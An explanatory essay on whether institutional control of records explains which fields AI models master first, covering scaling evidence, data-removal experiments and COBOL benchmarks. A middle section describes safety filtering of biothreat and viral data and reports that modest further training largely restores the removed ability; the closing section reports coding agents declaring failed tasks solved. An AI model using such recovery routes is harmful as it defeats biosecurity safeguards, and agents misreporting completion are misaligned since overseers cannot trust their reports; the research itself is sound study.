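# How institutional control of data shapes which domains AI masters first

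## The question, and three kinds of access to data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their skills from data, most of it records people left while writing, talking and working. The models have become very strong in some fields, computer programming above all, and remain weak in others. The order in which they became good at different tasks does not match how hard people find those tasks.

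Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks AI's uneven abilities in a yearly survey. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model scored 50.1% on reading analog clocks. Models outperformed human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark, but scored below 20% on replicating astrophysics results. The common word for this unevenness is "jagged". *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a jagged boundary between what AI can and can't do.

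Figures like the one for clocks go out of date quickly, and the low points have since moved. Mollick (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November and reported in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps now lay in taste and judgment rather than simple errors. When the model rebuilt a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website, its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own.

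One explanation for AI's uneven progress across domains is that hospitals, courts, banks and manufacturers hold the records of much skilled work, and AI developers often cannot train on them. If this explanation is right, models will master work sooner when developers can train on its records, regardless of how difficult the work is.

A model's *capability profile* is how well it performs in each field, as opposed to one overall score. A *data holder* is the institution that decides who may use a body of records, whether or not it legally owns them. A field is *open* if most of its working records, the ones people produce on the job, are public, and *closed* if most are in private hands. Medicine has many public textbooks, journals and exam questions, but it is still a closed field because the charts, orders and notes that doctors produce stay with the hospital.

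*Task difficulty* means how hard a task is for people, measured by the time and training a competent person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses only the time, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes as how long a human expert would take to complete the task. A task's difficulty for a model is a separate quantity. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty for models rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both multiply the human time by ten.

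All of those were software tasks, in a field with plenty of public code. Difficulty for humans and difficulty for models therefore differ somewhat even where data is open, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence that institutions are the cause. To implicate institutions, the mismatch would have to track their restrictions on data. The clock example doesn't do this, since no institution restricts access to pictures of clock faces. Neither do household chores, at which robots succeed only 12% of the time according to Stanford HAI. Hardly anyone records people folding laundry, so the obstacle is that little data exists, rather than that an institution withholds it.

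### Three claims

The institutional explanation rests on three claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. More relevant data in a field makes a model better in that field. This fails if a generally capable model gains little from extra records.
2. Law, contract, secrecy and cost settle who may use the data, and the difficulty of the work does not. This fails if the closed fields also tend to be the hard ones, perhaps because firms guard whatever is hard to do. Access and difficulty would then move together and nobody could easily tell which one had shaped the profile.
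3. Transfer and substitute data do not close the gap. Transfer is skill in one field gained by training on data from others. Substitute data is data that developers make or buy to stand in for records they cannot obtain, such as expert-written tasks, simulations and synthetic examples. This fails if a developer can get a model to the same level without the records.

The explanation holds only if all of these conditions are met. For example, if more data helps and institutions control it for reasons unrelated to a domain's difficulty, but substitutes work well, then the barriers raise developers' costs without much changing which domains AI is good at.

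There is already evidence that access to data cannot fully explain which domains AI masters first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how coding agents, models that carry out multi-step programming work, performed in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI presumably holds the data for both kinds of work. It may have richer records of one than the other, but no outside institution is denying it access to either.

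METR's latest evidence on skills relevant to AI research, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the findings on judgment. Models asked to design new evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although philosophy is about as open as any field. The rival explanation is that models improve fastest on checkable tasks, whose answers a computer can mark cheaply and automatically.

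### How records become skill

Developers train a model in stages, and private records could enter at any of them.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Bhatia demonstrates this with the 15-tile sliding puzzle, writing each solution as a sentence in a tiny artificial language and training a language model to continue such sentences, so that predicting the next word means choosing the next move.

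*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and to add skill in a specialty.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires tasks and a reliable way to score them, but much less human writing than pretraining.

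Bhatia could generate puzzle solutions at will, because the rules determine what a valid solution is. But rules can't generate a record of what happened to real patients on a ward, so that data has to come from the hospital or be imitated.

### One discharge summary

"Access to data" covers at least three permissions, and a hospital discharge summary can show how they differ. A doctor writes the summary when a patient leaves, recording why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, which medicines the patient should now take, and who should follow up.

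*Training access* is the permission and practical ability to train a model on records. A developer with training access to discharge summaries would use a large number of them, preferably with the underlying charts. The model would learn which details doctors keep or drop, and perhaps what tended to happen to the patients afterwards. It would retain what it learned when the developer supplied it to all its other customers, which is one reason a hospital might hesitate to grant this access.

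*Access at the time of use* lets a trained model read the records of the case it is working on without learning from them. For example, the hospital might give the model one patient's chart and ask for a draft summary. Reading the chart does not change the model's weights.

*Evaluation access* is the ability to test a model on real records from the field. For example, a tester gives the model a few hundred past charts, has doctors compare its drafts with the summaries their colleagues wrote, and counts omissions and errors. These records don't need to be used for training, and they shouldn't be, because a model that has already seen the answers will seem more capable than it is.

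A hospital can grant one kind of access and refuse the others. It might let a model draft summaries under a contract that forbids training on the charts, and never let an outside researcher measure how good the drafts are. Evaluation access seems scarce. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. Exam questions are also cheaper and quicker to use, so the figure does not show how much hospitals' refusals contribute. Reports of a model's strength or weakness in a closed field therefore often rest on tests that only loosely resemble the work.

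Access at the time of use can make up for some missing training. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console, and could find no public instructions for doing this. The model read the source of two existing control programs for the device, worked out how to light the keys and take input from the knob and joystick, and produced six games on the first try. The material it read contained everything it needed. A patient's chart leaves more out. It doesn't show how a thousand similar patients fared under a different drug, and an experienced doctor's judgment draws on something like that. How far reading can replace training probably depends a good deal on how much of the relevant knowledge is in the case file.

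Deployment counts are also a poor guide to the capability profile, because whether a model is deployed depends on more than what it can do. Stanford HAI puts AI adoption at 88% of organisations, while the deployment of agents remains in single digits across nearly all business functions. Weak models could explain the low use of agents, but so could liability, slow procurement, or software that the agents cannot log in to. The Learning Agency's *The Gap Between AI's Advanced Capabilities And Everyday Use* (2026) similarly argues that AI can seem highly capable in one setting and unreliable in another, depending on the tools, context, permissions and oversight. Adoption can also come before records are opened. Tools that write clinical notes from patient visits spread widely in 2025, although the field is still closed.

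### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

The most direct argument that data is the cause comes from Bobby Samuels, chief executive of Protege, a New York company that brokers data between its holders and AI developers. In *The world needs an AI lab — for Data*, Samuels notes that a model has the same architecture and runs on the same hardware whether it is writing code or interpreting a medical scan. Since it writes code superbly but breaks down on complex scans, Samuels concludes that the difference must lie in the data. The essay supports this with two historical examples. Yann LeCun's image-recognition networks of the late 1980s learned from nearly 10,000 handwritten digits that the US Postal Service had photographed and labelled. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition depended on ImageNet, a collection of more than 3.2 million images that took Fei-Fei Li's team three years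 to assemble. Samuels adds that "manufactured" data, a substitute that paid workers produce by completing well-defined tasks, lacks the complexity of records from real operations.

Protege has a large stake in this. It licenses data that includes clinical notes and medical images, and The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that it takes an average of 25% to 30% of a licensing deal. The essay appeared in the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led a $30 million investment in Protege in January 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026, in *Protege*).

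The interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument doesn't account for differences between code and medical scans other than data. A computer can run code to test whether it works, and developers have put far more effort into coding than into radiology. Holding the architecture constant doesn't rule out either explanation. The historical cases show that data was necessary, which few people dispute, but they don't show whether a lack of data explains where AI is weak today.

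Samuels is also inconsistent about where the barrier lies. When Protege announced an earlier funding round, Samuels called access to the right training data "the biggest bottleneck to AI’s progress". In the essay, which launches a research arm called DataLab, Samuels instead attributes the gap to a shortage of expertise in preparing data and denies that a lack of data is the real problem. Each diagnosis suits the product Protege was offering at the time. The second fits the institutional explanation less well, because a developer can fix a shortage of experts by hiring.

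A related view, held by people with more experience of factories, emphasizes the labour needed to make data usable. Much industrial data sits on paper, in scanned forms, or inside the machines that produced it. Before a model can learn from it, somebody must persuade each department to hand over its records, satisfy security rules that may conflict, and find out from the engineers what each column in a table means. The effort grows with the number of sources, and software removes only part of it. On this view, a company can own its records and want to use them, yet still lack training access in practice. A law that opened the records would leave most of this work undone.

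*AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, instead treats computing power as the main driver of progress. It holds that data matters chiefly because it lets developers use more computing power. One reason is that public text, together with images, video and audio, would last general-purpose models for at least a few more years of growth. The other is that developers can increasingly turn computation into data by having models generate attempts at problems and training on the results. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the study cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-made, checkable material led to trillions of tokens of generated training data.

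This conflicts with the institutional explanation less than it first appears to. Epoch AI is mostly explaining why models improve overall, and computing power could drive that improvement while data determined which domains improved most. Epoch AI allows for this, noting that models perform unequally across programming languages, presumably because some have less public code than others. It also expects specialist data to be crucial where there is no reason to expect transfer from other domains and where collecting the data takes special knowledge, skills or equipment. It concedes that there is little empirical evidence on which kinds of data will become more valuable. The main disagreement is over whether computation can substitute for restricted data. If it can produce useful training data in every field, restricted records will matter less each year. If that works only where a machine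 can check the answer, hospitals and courts will keep much of their influence over what models learn to do.

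## How the amount of data in a field affects what a model can do there

The first of the three claims, that more data in a field makes a model better at it, is fairly easy to test. Researchers can count the relevant examples in a training set and compare that number with the model's scores, or they can remove a field from the training set and see what the model loses. Both kinds of evidence support the claim, but they also show that the benefit shrinks quickly as data accumulates and that a model learns a good deal about a field from data outside it.

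A single record changes a model very little. Suppose a discharge summary records that a doctor started a patient on apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. If the model gave "apixaban" a low probability as the next word, pretraining on the summary makes the name slightly more likely in similar contexts. Other summaries that pair the drug with the diagnosis have the same effect, while the peculiarities of individual patients mostly cancel out. Once the model predicts the common pairing well, further examples of it hardly change the model. It still has to learn rarer cases, such as the patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug, and a developer needs many more records to find enough of those.

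### The log-linear relation

A simple formula describes these diminishing returns:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10}(n)$$

*n* is the number of relevant examples in the training data, and *b* is how many percentage points of accuracy the model gains each time *n* grows tenfold. The constant *a* is the accuracy the formula gives for a single example. It accounts for everything other than *n*, including how hard the task is for the model and what the model has learned from other fields.

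The best-known evidence comes from image models. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied 10 models that match pictures to descriptions and 24 that generate pictures from text. It took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", from 27 standard tests and counted the examples in five training datasets where each concept appeared in both the picture and its caption. Across models, datasets and ways of scoring, performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that count. Each equal improvement therefore required several times more data than the one before.

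This correlation may arise partly because common things are easier to recognise. A dog is probably easier to recognise than a wormsnake whatever the training set contains. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, in case common concepts scored well only because the training data contained near-copies of the test. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear pattern remained. It also remained in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, with a deliberately different mix of concepts. This second check better addresses the concern about easy concepts, because the mix no longer follows what is common on the web. However, the plotted lines average many concepts together, so results for individual concepts are less tidy.

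The study also found that more than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in every dataset. These were largely the same concepts each time, even though the datasets differed greatly in size and in how their makers had assembled them, so collecting more of the web mostly adds more of what developers already have. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, the models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test. The gap was smaller for more capable models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for every point on ImageNet. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how performance varies with the amount of data than of what any current model can recognise.

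Counting examples is harder with text, because it's unclear what makes a document relevant to a task. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used a crude measure, word overlap. For each word in a test, they looked up how frequent the word is in a training dataset, then averaged over the test's words:

$$\text{mismatch} = -\sum_{w} Q(w) \log_2 P(w)$$

*Q(w)* is the word's share of the test and *P(w)* its share of the training data. A drop of one bit in the mismatch means the test's words are, on a geometric average, twice as frequent in the training data. The team trained models of 0.4, 1.3 and 3.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on four public text datasets and gave them 10 standard tests. On every test, models did better when their training data had the lower mismatch. The measure also identified cases where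 a dataset's reputation was misleading. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, scored highest on science questions but did worse on tests of everyday common sense than models trained on an older, less selective dataset.

Datasets differ in many ways besides their vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the overlap within individual datasets. They ranked each dataset's documents by how well their words matched seven of the tests, kept the best-matching 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained each model on the same amount of text. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points for each bit of mismatch removed in one dataset, and by about 8 in another. Accuracy on four other tests, which the team had not used to select documents, showed no consistent trend. When the team deleted documents that shared long word sequences with the tests, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point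 improvement remained, so leaked test questions explained only a small part of the gain.

This is good evidence that relevant text causes improvement on the matching test, at least in small models. But word overlap did not predict the order of results on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. This is expected for arithmetic, since a model can see the word "multiply" many times without learning to multiply.

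### What a partial release is worth

Because a model's performance rises with the logarithm of *n*, an institution that releases only a small part of its archive can still provide a disproportionate share of the benefit. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that *b* is 10 points and that a closed archive holds 1,000 times as many relevant examples as the public record. Opening the whole archive multiplies *n* by about 1,000, or three factors of ten, so the model gains about 30 points. Opening 1% of it adds 10 times the public record and gains about 10 points, a third of the full benefit.

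The result depends heavily on how large the archive is compared with what is already public:

| Share of the archive released | Gain if the archive is 1,000 times the public record | Gain if it is 10 times the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 points | less than 0.1 |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.4 |
| 10% | 20 points | 3 points |
| 100% | 30 points | 10 points |

Small releases therefore matter most in the most closed fields, where refusal by most institutions may accomplish little if a few agree. Suppose one hospital group licenses its data, which makes up 1% of the larger archive, and this produces the 10-point gain. The same amount of data from a second group then adds less than 3 points, so the second group has less bargaining power and its refusal does less to limit the model. For the same reason, anyone who wants to keep an ability out of a model has to withhold nearly all the relevant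 data, which is a problem for rules that restrict hazardous data.

The formula fails in several ways, some of which affect the example. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 85% can't gain 30 points. The curve must flatten near 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, also near the score expected from guessing.

Much of a hospital's text is duplicated because doctors use templates and copy passages from the previous day's note. A model learns far less from a thousand near-identical notes than from a thousand different ones, so *n* should count only distinct examples. For a large archive, that could be much smaller than the total number of notes.

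A release is also rarely a random sample. If the 1% comes from one city hospital, the model may learn that hospital's patients and habits and still do poorly on rural clinics. Selection can also help the developer. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues replaced the web portion of a late training stage with its best-matching documents and trained on a tenth as much text overall. The model kept about 70% of the stage's improvement on one broad knowledge test and all of it on a harder version. A holder that releases a small but well-chosen set could therefore give developers more than the set's size suggests.

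Low data quality seems to matter less than one might expect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that poor web text hurts models trained with little computing power, but that large models trained for long enough tolerate it and even benefit from it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to train on messy records. But the result may not apply to records such as a factory table whose column headings nobody can interpret, because even bad web text is mostly prose.

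### Transfer from other fields

The log-linear formula includes transfer in the constant *a*. Other researchers have tried to measure transfer separately, starting with how much field data general training can replace.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, answered in units of data. They took a model that had first trained on a large body of general text and then on a smaller specialist dataset, and measured how well it did. Then they worked out how much specialist data a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. The difference is the "effective data transferred". When specialist data is scarce, it follows a power law:

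$$D_T = k \, (D_F)^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

*D_T* is the effective data transferred, *D_F* the amount of specialist data, *N* the number of parameters, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit to their results. General training effectively multiplies the specialist dataset, and the multiplier grows with model size. Without general training, making a model larger eventually stopped helping because the specialist data ran out, but models with general training kept improving with size, although more slowly. A developer with a fixed set of hospital records can therefore get more out of them by starting from a larger general model.

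The exponents also depend on how close the two kinds of data are and on the direction of transfer. Training on general English might help a model read patient charts far more than training on patient charts would help it write general English.

A later formula makes the limits of transfer easier to see. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) relates a model's prediction error in a field, *L*, to the amount of general training data, *p*, and the amount of field data, *f*:

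$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\, f^{-\beta} + E$$

*E* is the error that no amount of training removes, because the text is partly unpredictable. As general data grows, the term with *p* shrinks towards zero, but *G*, the "transfer gap", stays. Once that term is near zero, only field data reduces the error further. A model with enough general training needs few field records if *G* is small, but if *G* is large, the developer has to obtain the records or find a substitute.

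If *β* is 0.3 and more general training halves the quantity in brackets, the model reaches the same error with about a tenth of the field data, because halving the bracket divides the data needed by 2 to the power 1/0.3. This saving has a limit, since transfer can never take the bracket below *G*. Whether the institutional explanation is right about a given field depends largely on the size of *G* there. The study fitted the formula using a single 2.8-billion-parameter model, and *G* for hospital or court records could be quite different from anything the study measured.

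The newest formula comes from an experiment that withheld data on purpose. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on chess games written as text. They left every move in the text, but for positions where the king was in check, about 7% of the total, they trained the model on only a fraction *f* of the replies. Comparing models that were equally good at the rest of chess, they found

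$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(\text{all}) + (1-f) \cdot \text{odds}(\text{none})$$

where the odds are those of choosing a legal escape over a move that leaves the king in danger. *Odds(all)* belongs to a model trained on all the replies, and *odds(none)* to one trained on none. Late in training, the model with none had about 1.5% of the odds of the model with all. Suppose the fully trained model escapes correctly 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. The formula then gives 22% for a model that trained on no replies, 68% for one that trained on a tenth of them, and 86% for one that trained on three-tenths. As in the archive example, the first slice of data does most of the work.

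The formula closely matched the chess results without being fitted to the partly trained models. It also worked reasonably well for a 7-billion-parameter model learning the capitals of countries. For six other skills, it was often far off until the researchers added a fitted adjustment, so it's probably unwise to apply it to a profession.

Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check ever occurs. When these models were shown a check and limited to legal replies, they ranked the human player's move first about 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. General chess had taught them nearly everything about which move is good, but not the rule that a player must get out of check. A related model, which saw checks in the text but never trained on the replies, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check.

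If professional work is at all similar, a model might show decent general judgment in a closed field but lack important knowledge of its local rules. Although the analogy is loose, it fits the common complaint that a model's draft reads like an expert's but breaks a convention every practitioner knows.

### Removing a field before training

The strongest evidence that data causes skill comes from experiments that remove a field from one model's training data and compare that model with an otherwise identical one. Most of this work was done by AI safety researchers trying to keep models from learning dangerous things, but the experiments also show what happens to a model when someone withholds a field's data.

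In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages with the medical content removed. For some models they removed whole medical documents, and for others they removed individual medical words and phrases, even from documents about other subjects.

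The largest models scored close to chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. In answers to ordinary health questions, one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in the humanities and in sciences outside biology and medicine did not noticeably change. Removing words and phrases slightly lowered scores in biology, the field closest to medicine.

The effect of removing medicine from the training data depended heavily on how thoroughly the researchers did it. Removing whole documents worsened the largest model's predictions of medical text as much as cutting its training computation about 30-fold. Removing medical words and phrases wherever they appeared was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. Much of a model's medical ability evidently comes from brief passages in documents that aren't about medicine, such as a news report on a war that mentions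 an outbreak of disease. Information about closed fields gets out in the same way. A hospital can keep its charts private, but memoirs, lawsuits, news stories and patients' forum posts still describe some of what happens there.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment on a subject closer to the real concern. The researchers removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, 8% to 9% of the total, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of related knowledge, which offers no list of answers to choose from. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no apparent decline.

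The filtered models still did well on the same kind of question when they were given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. So if a fact fits in a paragraph, supplying it when the model is used nearly makes up for leaving it out of the training data. But O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that the abstract made the answer trivial, and few tasks in a hospital or a bank are like that.

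O'Brien and colleagues also discuss a case where filtering works badly. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models did not reliably resist producing it. O'Brien's team suspects that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. If they are right, an institution that withholds records has much more influence over what a model knows than over tendencies like rudeness.

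Evo 2, a biology model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The model predicts those genomes poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects, although it was competitive with leading models on human and bacterial proteins.

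Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, so one can't tell how much of this weakness comes from the exclusion, since viral proteins might also be hard to model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral proteins. Scale still helped the filtered models a little with viruses, presumably through transfer, but they fell further behind the unfiltered models as size increased. Rathi and Radford found the same widening gap in medicine.

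The damage was also uneven within the field. Most of it fell on one family of viruses, the one the unfiltered models predicted best, while performance on two other families barely dropped in the mutation tests. Withholding data does the most harm on tasks where a model would have learned a lot from it, so a closed archive might be very valuable for some tasks in a profession and nearly worthless for others.

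### How long the loss lasts

Although the gap widens with scale, further training on the missing data can quickly close it. Maiwald and colleagues found that modest further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly concludes that excluding data from Evo 2 gives only limited protection against further training on related data. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* were more resistant, withstanding more than ten times as much further training as models with safeguards added afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider even that amount large in absolute terms, and they expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

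Marosi and Antal measured how quickly a model recovers knowledge of harmless subjects after they are filtered from its training data. They cut the share of documents about Rust, a programming language, to 3% of its normal level in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for an unfiltered one. When the full data returned, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training text the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. Before the data returned, 18% of the filtered model's programs compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid Rust, against 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of the original run, the figures were 37% and 41%. COBOL is scarce in training data without deliberate filtering, because its working code sits mostly inside banks and governments.

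To test whether a well-trained model simply learns anything quickly, the researchers taught their chess models a scrambled version of the rule for escaping check, which was equally hard to learn from scratch but unrelated to real chess. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn it as to learn the true rule. They had already learned much of what the true rule depends on, even though their scores on it were poor.

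Better models also recovered with less data. One measure of this is how far a model's general progress had passed the level at which the skill would normally appear. In chess and web text, the data needed fell about tenfold for each unit on that measure. The evidence on model size is less consistent. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. One likely reason is that the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger medical models trained for longer.

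On this evidence, a data holder that refuses access only delays a skill. The delay could last for decades, because fast recovery requires the records the holder is withholding. If the holder changes its mind, or a rival sells its records, a strong general model may catch up within a single round of training. A low score in a closed field is therefore a poor guide to how soon a model could become competent there. All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and most didn't use reinforcement learning, so leading models could well recover at different rates.

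### Facts, working steps and recorded outcomes

These experiments also differ from what real institutions do. Rathi and Radford removed all medical material, including textbooks, but a hospital that refuses to share its charts leaves textbooks available. We can better judge how much the refusal limits a model by separating three kinds of data.

*Facts* are statements that hold beyond a single case, such as the usual dose of apixaban or the deadline for filing an appeal. *Working steps* record how somebody got from a problem to a result, such as the tests a doctor ordered and in what order, a diagnosis the doctor later dropped, or the drafts of a contract. *Recorded outcomes* are what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient bled, the borrower repaid or the part cracked.

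Professions publish most of their facts because they have to train newcomers. They publish fewer working steps, and those they do publish tend to be cleaned up. A case report in a medical journal usually leaves out the hours the doctors spent on the wrong idea. Some outcomes are published in summary form, such as how many patients in each group of a clinical trial had a stroke. But the records that link one patient's details to the doctors' decisions and the result mostly stay in the hospital's files. Institutions therefore tend to have much more control over working steps and outcomes than over facts.

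Facts are also the easiest kind of data to do without, as the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* showed. Working steps probably transfer in part, since many kinds of work involve weighing evidence and noticing contradictions. The chess models were also good at ranking moves they had never trained on, which suggests some transfer. Steps that depend on local convention are less likely to transfer. Outcomes seem the hardest to replace, since a model can only guess at them from general knowledge.

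This changes what *n* should count in the log-linear formula. A million discharge summaries with no follow-up might teach a model to write excellent summaries but very little about which treatments worked. A far smaller set that links each decision to its result could teach it more about that. An institution can also release the finished documents but withhold the outcomes. The field then appears to have plenty of open data, but models still lack what they need for tasks that depend on knowing what happened next.

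None of the removal experiments tested this directly. They deleted facts, steps and outcomes together, or used material such as chess moves and protein sequences, where the distinction hardly applies. A more direct test would require access to a profession's case records. Researchers would leave the profession's textbooks in the training data, remove only the case records, and then measure the model's performance on real cases.

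## Software, proteins and weather: when access and difficulty come apart

Without that experiment, the best evidence comes from comparing similar kinds of work whose records are not equally accessible to developers. Software offers several such comparisons, because some code is public and some is kept inside companies, and programmers can write the same program in a language with plenty of public code or one with little. Protein structures and weather forecasts allow a comparison in the other direction, because people found both problems extremely hard, yet AI made fast progress on them using open archives.

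### COBOL

COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, still runs core systems at the banks, insurers and government agencies that hold most of its code. The language isn't unusually hard. Its designers wanted it to read somewhat like English, and companies have trained programmers in it for decades. If access to data matters much, models should write COBOL far worse than they write Python programs of the same difficulty.

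GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, wrote COBOL far worse than Python. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *COBOL-Coder* that it solved 16.4% of the exercises in COBOLEval at the first attempt. COBOLEval is a COBOL version of a well-known set of short Python exercises, on which OpenAI had reported a score of about 90%. The exercises are nearly the same in both languages, so the comparison comes close to holding difficulty constant. The Python answers have been online since 2021, which probably inflates the Python score, but that can't explain why 58% of GPT-4o's COBOL programs failed to compile. The model could evidently work out most of the exercises but couldn't write the solutions in valid COBOL.

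Dau and colleagues also measured how little COBOL is public. They searched GitHub, the main public host of code, and had 40,829 files after removing duplicates and unusable ones. Many didn't compile, often because pieces were missing, so the team had GPT-4o repair them in up to three rounds, using the compiler's error messages. This left 31,492 programs that compiled, about 38.4 million tokens. StarCoder2, a general coding model, trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, around 100,000 times as much. That ratio overstates the shortage, because the trillions cover many languages. DeepSeek-Coder trained on about 2 trillion tokens in 87 languages, an average of 23 billion per language, which is still 600 times the COBOL collection. Under the log-linear relation, each tenfold cut in data lowers performance by the same amount, and a 600-fold shortage equals almost three such cuts.

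The team then fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on COBOL. It solved 49.3% of the exercises, and 74% of its programs compiled. No bank had to release anything for this. The training data included public COBOL programs, some textbooks and tutorials, and Java programs translated into COBOL by GPT-4o, which itself solved only one exercise in six. A compiler rejected the invalid translations, and two further checks removed those that seemed to do something different from the original. Before the last check, translations outnumbered the public programs about seven to one.

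The result supports the claim that relevant data improves a model, and it counts against the claim that substitute data can't close the gap. It is less clear how far substitutes close it. On a second test, COBOLCodeBench, the fine-tuned model solved only 4.35% of the problems, although no other model solved any. A model can learn COBOL's grammar from translated Java, but the translations probably contain few of the data layouts and coding habits found in real mainframe programs.

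Models are also much weaker at writing COBOL than at reading it. Versions of the fine-tuned model translated short programs from COBOL into Java correctly up to 84% of the time, but from Java into COBOL only 35% of the time. Kalmantic had models document 200 real COBOL programs and checked each statement about a program's behaviour by running the program. General models, including GPT-4o, scored 86% to 90%, slightly below the 88% to 92% of specialised COBOL tools. Models seem to read COBOL well by drawing on other programming languages and English, but to write it they need to have seen the exact forms it requires.

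### Silent errors

Models also do poorly on larger COBOL tasks, but the cause is harder to identify. Factory, a company that sells a coding agent called Droid, built a test from hundreds of tasks in six families of old programming languages. Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) tried 12 combinations of model and agent on it in *Legacy-Bench*. Scores in Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026) range from 16.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 42.5% for GPT-5.3 Codex, although leading models of that time passed 70% on standard tests of modern code. COBOL made up 46% of the tasks, so a proportional share of the 44 tasks that no model solved would have been about 20, but 31 of them were in COBOL.

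The age of the language doesn't explain this. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 81% of the tasks in BASIC, which is almost as old as COBOL, though BASIC made up only 6% of the test. Another difference, unrelated to training data, is that COBOL's errors tend to be silent. A Java program that fails usually stops and reports where, but a COBOL program with a badly defined number field often runs to the end and prints a plausible but wrong figure. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 hidden tests still passed. Across the benchmark, agents treated the task as solved in 97% of their failures.

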